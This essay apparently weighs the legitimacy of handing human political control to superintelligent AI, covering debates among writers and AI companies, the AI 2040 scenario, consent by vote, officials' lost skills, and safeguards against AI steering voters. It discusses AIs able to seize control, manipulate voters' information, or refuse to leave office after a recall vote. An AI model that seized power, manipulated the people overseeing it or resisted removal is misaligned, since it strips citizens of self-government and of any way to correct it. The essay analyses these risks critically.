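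Zhou's refusal can't settle the matter by itself. Every country contains people who never consented to its laws but still have to pay taxes. People who lose a vote usually have good reason to put up with the result, because they can campaign, win the next vote and change the law. His objection is strongest against a permanent handover, which would take that reason away.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he dislikes handing control to AI but thinks every other plan he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. One such plan comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one or make it work.

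Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that humans can stay in charge for long, because AIs will far surpass them and competition will reward whoever relies on AI most. The two writers make similar predictions, but one concludes that we should choose our AI rulers carefully, while the other would rather not create them. Their prediction depends on competition continuing. If countries could agree to limit it, they would have more options, but they would have to maintain the agreement for as long as anyone could break it.

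### What the companies say

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that AI executives were pushing back against the view, which it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. The executives had not publicly named the company. Mowshowitz calls Axios's account uncharitable at best, since people already let AI make some decisions. He also notes that the criticism often comes from OpenAI, a competitor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that he or his company supports handover, which Mowshowitz finds consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

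In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) replies that people could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Critics have also circulated a 2023 Anthropic slide that mentions a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval, and says the words weren't Amodei's. A three-year-old slide is weak evidence of what Amodei wants now, though it shows that somebody at Anthropic had thought about the idea.

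OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web reported that they also want AI companies to agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. But an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that handing control to AI is easy to oppose in principle, and that organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to AI because this has brought them success.

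Kokotajlo's distinction shows what these denials leave open. A company could promise that humans will always make the important decisions while building AIs that could seize control if they tried. He introduced the two terms partly so that critics could point this out. Outsiders would learn more from facts they could check, such as how much of a company's AI research its own AIs now do. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to require reports on this.

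### What *AI 2040* leaves people to decide

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a way to limit the competition. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Companies publish all their AI research so that dozens around the world can catch up and governments can check that everyone is following the rules. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the world spends a cautious decade making AI safe, spreading its power widely and keeping the process reversible.

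People therefore keep some major decisions during the 2030s, including how fast AI may advance, which systems companies may build and what those systems may learn. The plan also aims to stop a tiny group, or one person, from controlling the only army of superintelligences. It predicts such control if the race continues and the companies manage to align their AIs.

It is less clear how much people would decide after 2040. Teslo calls the scenario the most concrete account of handover anyone has offered. If she is right, the scenario contributes to human agency mainly by giving people ten more years to work out whether to hand over power and on what terms.

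Even those ten years would be hard to follow. In the scenario's economic model, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 per cent a year. No country has ever had to write laws for an economy growing that fast. Slower change would give people more time to understand it, but would also delay benefits such as cures for diseases.

The politics may be the weakest part of the plan. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario assumes that America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they naturally would. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post asks why the American government wouldn't take over the AI companies, since many voters would like that and the legal powers exist. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, so it doesn't have to show that the plan is likely. But the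 plan protects people's say in collective decisions only if governments follow it, and a government that seized the companies would concentrate the power that the plan tries to spread.

### Whether a vote could authorise handover

Even if a country had time to decide and its citizens voted on a handover, those who voted no would not have consented to it. Elections can give a government authority without every citizen's consent, partly because everyone has an equal say and can try again later.

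A majority could vote to give an AI temporary power, such as running the tax office for five years. The minority would then have lost an ordinary political argument. A permanent grant is much harder to defend, because it uses majority rule once and then denies that power to later majorities. If 58 per cent of voters have the authority to hand over power today, 58 per cent should have the authority to take it back in ten years.

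Countries make some irreversible decisions by ordinary means. They flood valleys to build reservoirs, and some constitutions contain clauses that nobody may amend. Each of these decisions binds later citizens on one subject and leaves them free to govern themselves on the rest, whereas a full handover to AI would cover every subject.

People who are not yet born, or are too young to vote, have the strongest complaint. If new adults replace 2 per cent of the electorate each year, and yes and no voters die at the same rate, only about half of the original voters will be left after 35 years (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493). Even if every adult had voted, the 58 per cent who voted yes would then make up about 29 per cent of the electorate (0.58 × 0.493). A constitution has the same problem, but later generations can usually amend it, and they give it some support by leaving it alone.

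Voters would also need to know what they were permitting. Bentham's Bulldog lists conditions that an AI should meet before people hand over most decisions. Voters could check some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Evidence that Bentham's Bulldog suggests | What an ordinary voter could judge |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden aims | Good behaviour when the AI could get away with worse, or study of its inner workings | Whether independent experts agree |
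| Skill at philosophy | Benchmarks and a survey of professional philosophers | Whether the philosophers agree |
| Stable preferences | Consistent aims that change only for good reasons | Some of it, by watching for unexplained reversals |
| A tested record | Success at lower-stakes work such as running a company, then a period of advising on important decisions | Quite a lot, because the results would be visible |

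Not knowing what an AI would do is a more serious problem for voters' consent than not understanding its circuits, since they don't need to understand a finance minister's brain either. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs whose values keep changing as they reflect, so voters who liked such an AI's values at the time of a referendum would be authorising whatever it came to value later. People consent to an action under a particular description, and "whatever it concludes is best" describes hardly anything. People accept similar uncertainty about future generations, but those generations will be human and will have to live with the results.

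Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise that would reduce the problem. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about what happens on Earth, so many might accept this. A country could do something similar by reserving schools, courts or whole regions for human government. Dissenters could live in those regions, though they would still have to trade with an AI-run economy.

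An emergency might be a reason to hand more decisions to AI. Kokotajlo imagines an arms race close to world war, in which people put AIs in charge because every other option is worse. AIs might also be able to enforce a treaty between countries that don't trust each other's leaders. But even a severe emergency doesn't usually call for permanent powers. Britain held no general election during the Second World War, but Parliament postponed it by only a year at a time.

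### Taking decisions back

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might choose to return power to humans. They might decide that the handover was a mistake, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it. They might also hand decisions back after finishing a limited job, such as dealing with a hostile superintelligence, and before the next stage begins. The post therefore recommends keeping human institutions in place, and it predicts that people will stay busy advising the AIs and telling them what humans value.

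Keeping the institutions may not be enough, because, as one reader of the post points out, they could formally survive while the people in them forget how to govern. Reviewing an AI's proposals doesn't give officials practice in coming up with options, choosing under pressure and carrying a plan through. AI would probably take over the hardest decisions first, and officials learn judgement from making those. The better the AI performed, the more wasteful it would seem to keep people trained, and they might not notice they had lost the skills until they tried to take over from it.

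Suppose 8 per cent of the officials who have run a ministry themselves retire each year, and nobody replaces them.

| Years since handover | Share of experienced officials left |
|---|---|
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 20 | 19% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the officials who stay forget nothing. A right to take power back after five years could therefore be much more useful than the same right after twenty. A country could slow the decline by having officials run some services without AI, but citizens who used those services might get worse treatment than their neighbours. Exercises based on past crises would cost less, though officials might take them less seriously.

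Voters would also need to judge the AI without the AI steering them. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes one possible safeguard. Before a person reads an essay that an AI recommends, the AI tells her who wrote it and how much AI thinking about human minds went into it. The AI must also pick the essay from a fixed list of 10 million. This limits how precisely it can tailor the choice to her, because a choice from 10 million items carries at most about 23 yes-or-no answers' worth of information (log₂ 10,000,000 ≈ 23.3).

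The limit is less strict than it sounds if the AI makes a recommendation every week. Over a five-year term, its 260 recommendations would together carry as much information as about 6,000 yes-or-no answers. An AI government that also chose people's news would make many more choices. Before voting on whether to keep that government, people would need some information that it had neither written nor selected.

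### What polls measure

Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people who work on AI safety support it, with more support inside the AI companies. Teslo based this estimate on her contacts, so it is weak evidence of the exact share.

An older survey suggests that public opinion depends on what exactly people would be handing over. *European Tech Insights 2021*, by IE University in Spain, asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of people in Britain were opposed.

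People gave those answers before ChatGPT was released, and some may have cared more about having fewer politicians than about having an AI. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, they questioned about 250 people in each country, which gives a margin of error of around 6 percentage points. The proposal would also have given the AI much less power than a handover, since human members could have outvoted it and a later parliament could have removed it. To learn whether people would accept permanent AI rule, pollsters would have to tell them it was permanent. They could ask half the sample the same question but include a right to remove the AI, then compare the answers.

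### The country that votes for an AI government

In the country from the opening cases, 58 per cent of voters approve an AI that will set taxes, draft laws and run the ministries. If its term is five years, the vote can authorise it much as an election authorises a government. The 42 per cent who voted no would have to obey its laws, but they would keep their rights and their chance to win the next vote. If its powers are permanent, 58 per cent is not enough, and a larger majority would help only a little, because even a unanimous vote couldn't include people who had not been born.

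The terms should make human government the default, so that the AI's powers end after five years unless voters renew them. Otherwise the AI could stay in office because parliament was divided or nobody had organized a vote. The country should also keep enough experienced officials to take over, and let independent inspectors see how often human objections change what the AI does.

Five years might still be too long if the AI can betray the country from its first day in office. A recall vote protects people only if the AI obeys the result, and voters can't settle whether to trust it with power by writing better terms. They would need good evidence beforehand that it would step down, and they should limit what it controls until then. They could start by giving it one ministry and keep the army and the vote count in human hands.

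Even an honest AI could become hard to vote out. Suppose it has made the country rich and pays every household a monthly dividend that covers the rent. People are free to remove it at the end of its term, but many would worry about losing the payments, and few would remember how the ministries worked without it. If they renewed its powers, the ballots wouldn't show whether they were happy with it or couldn't afford to lose the dividend. The country could make the choice freer by putting several years of dividends into a fund that would pay people whichever way they voted.
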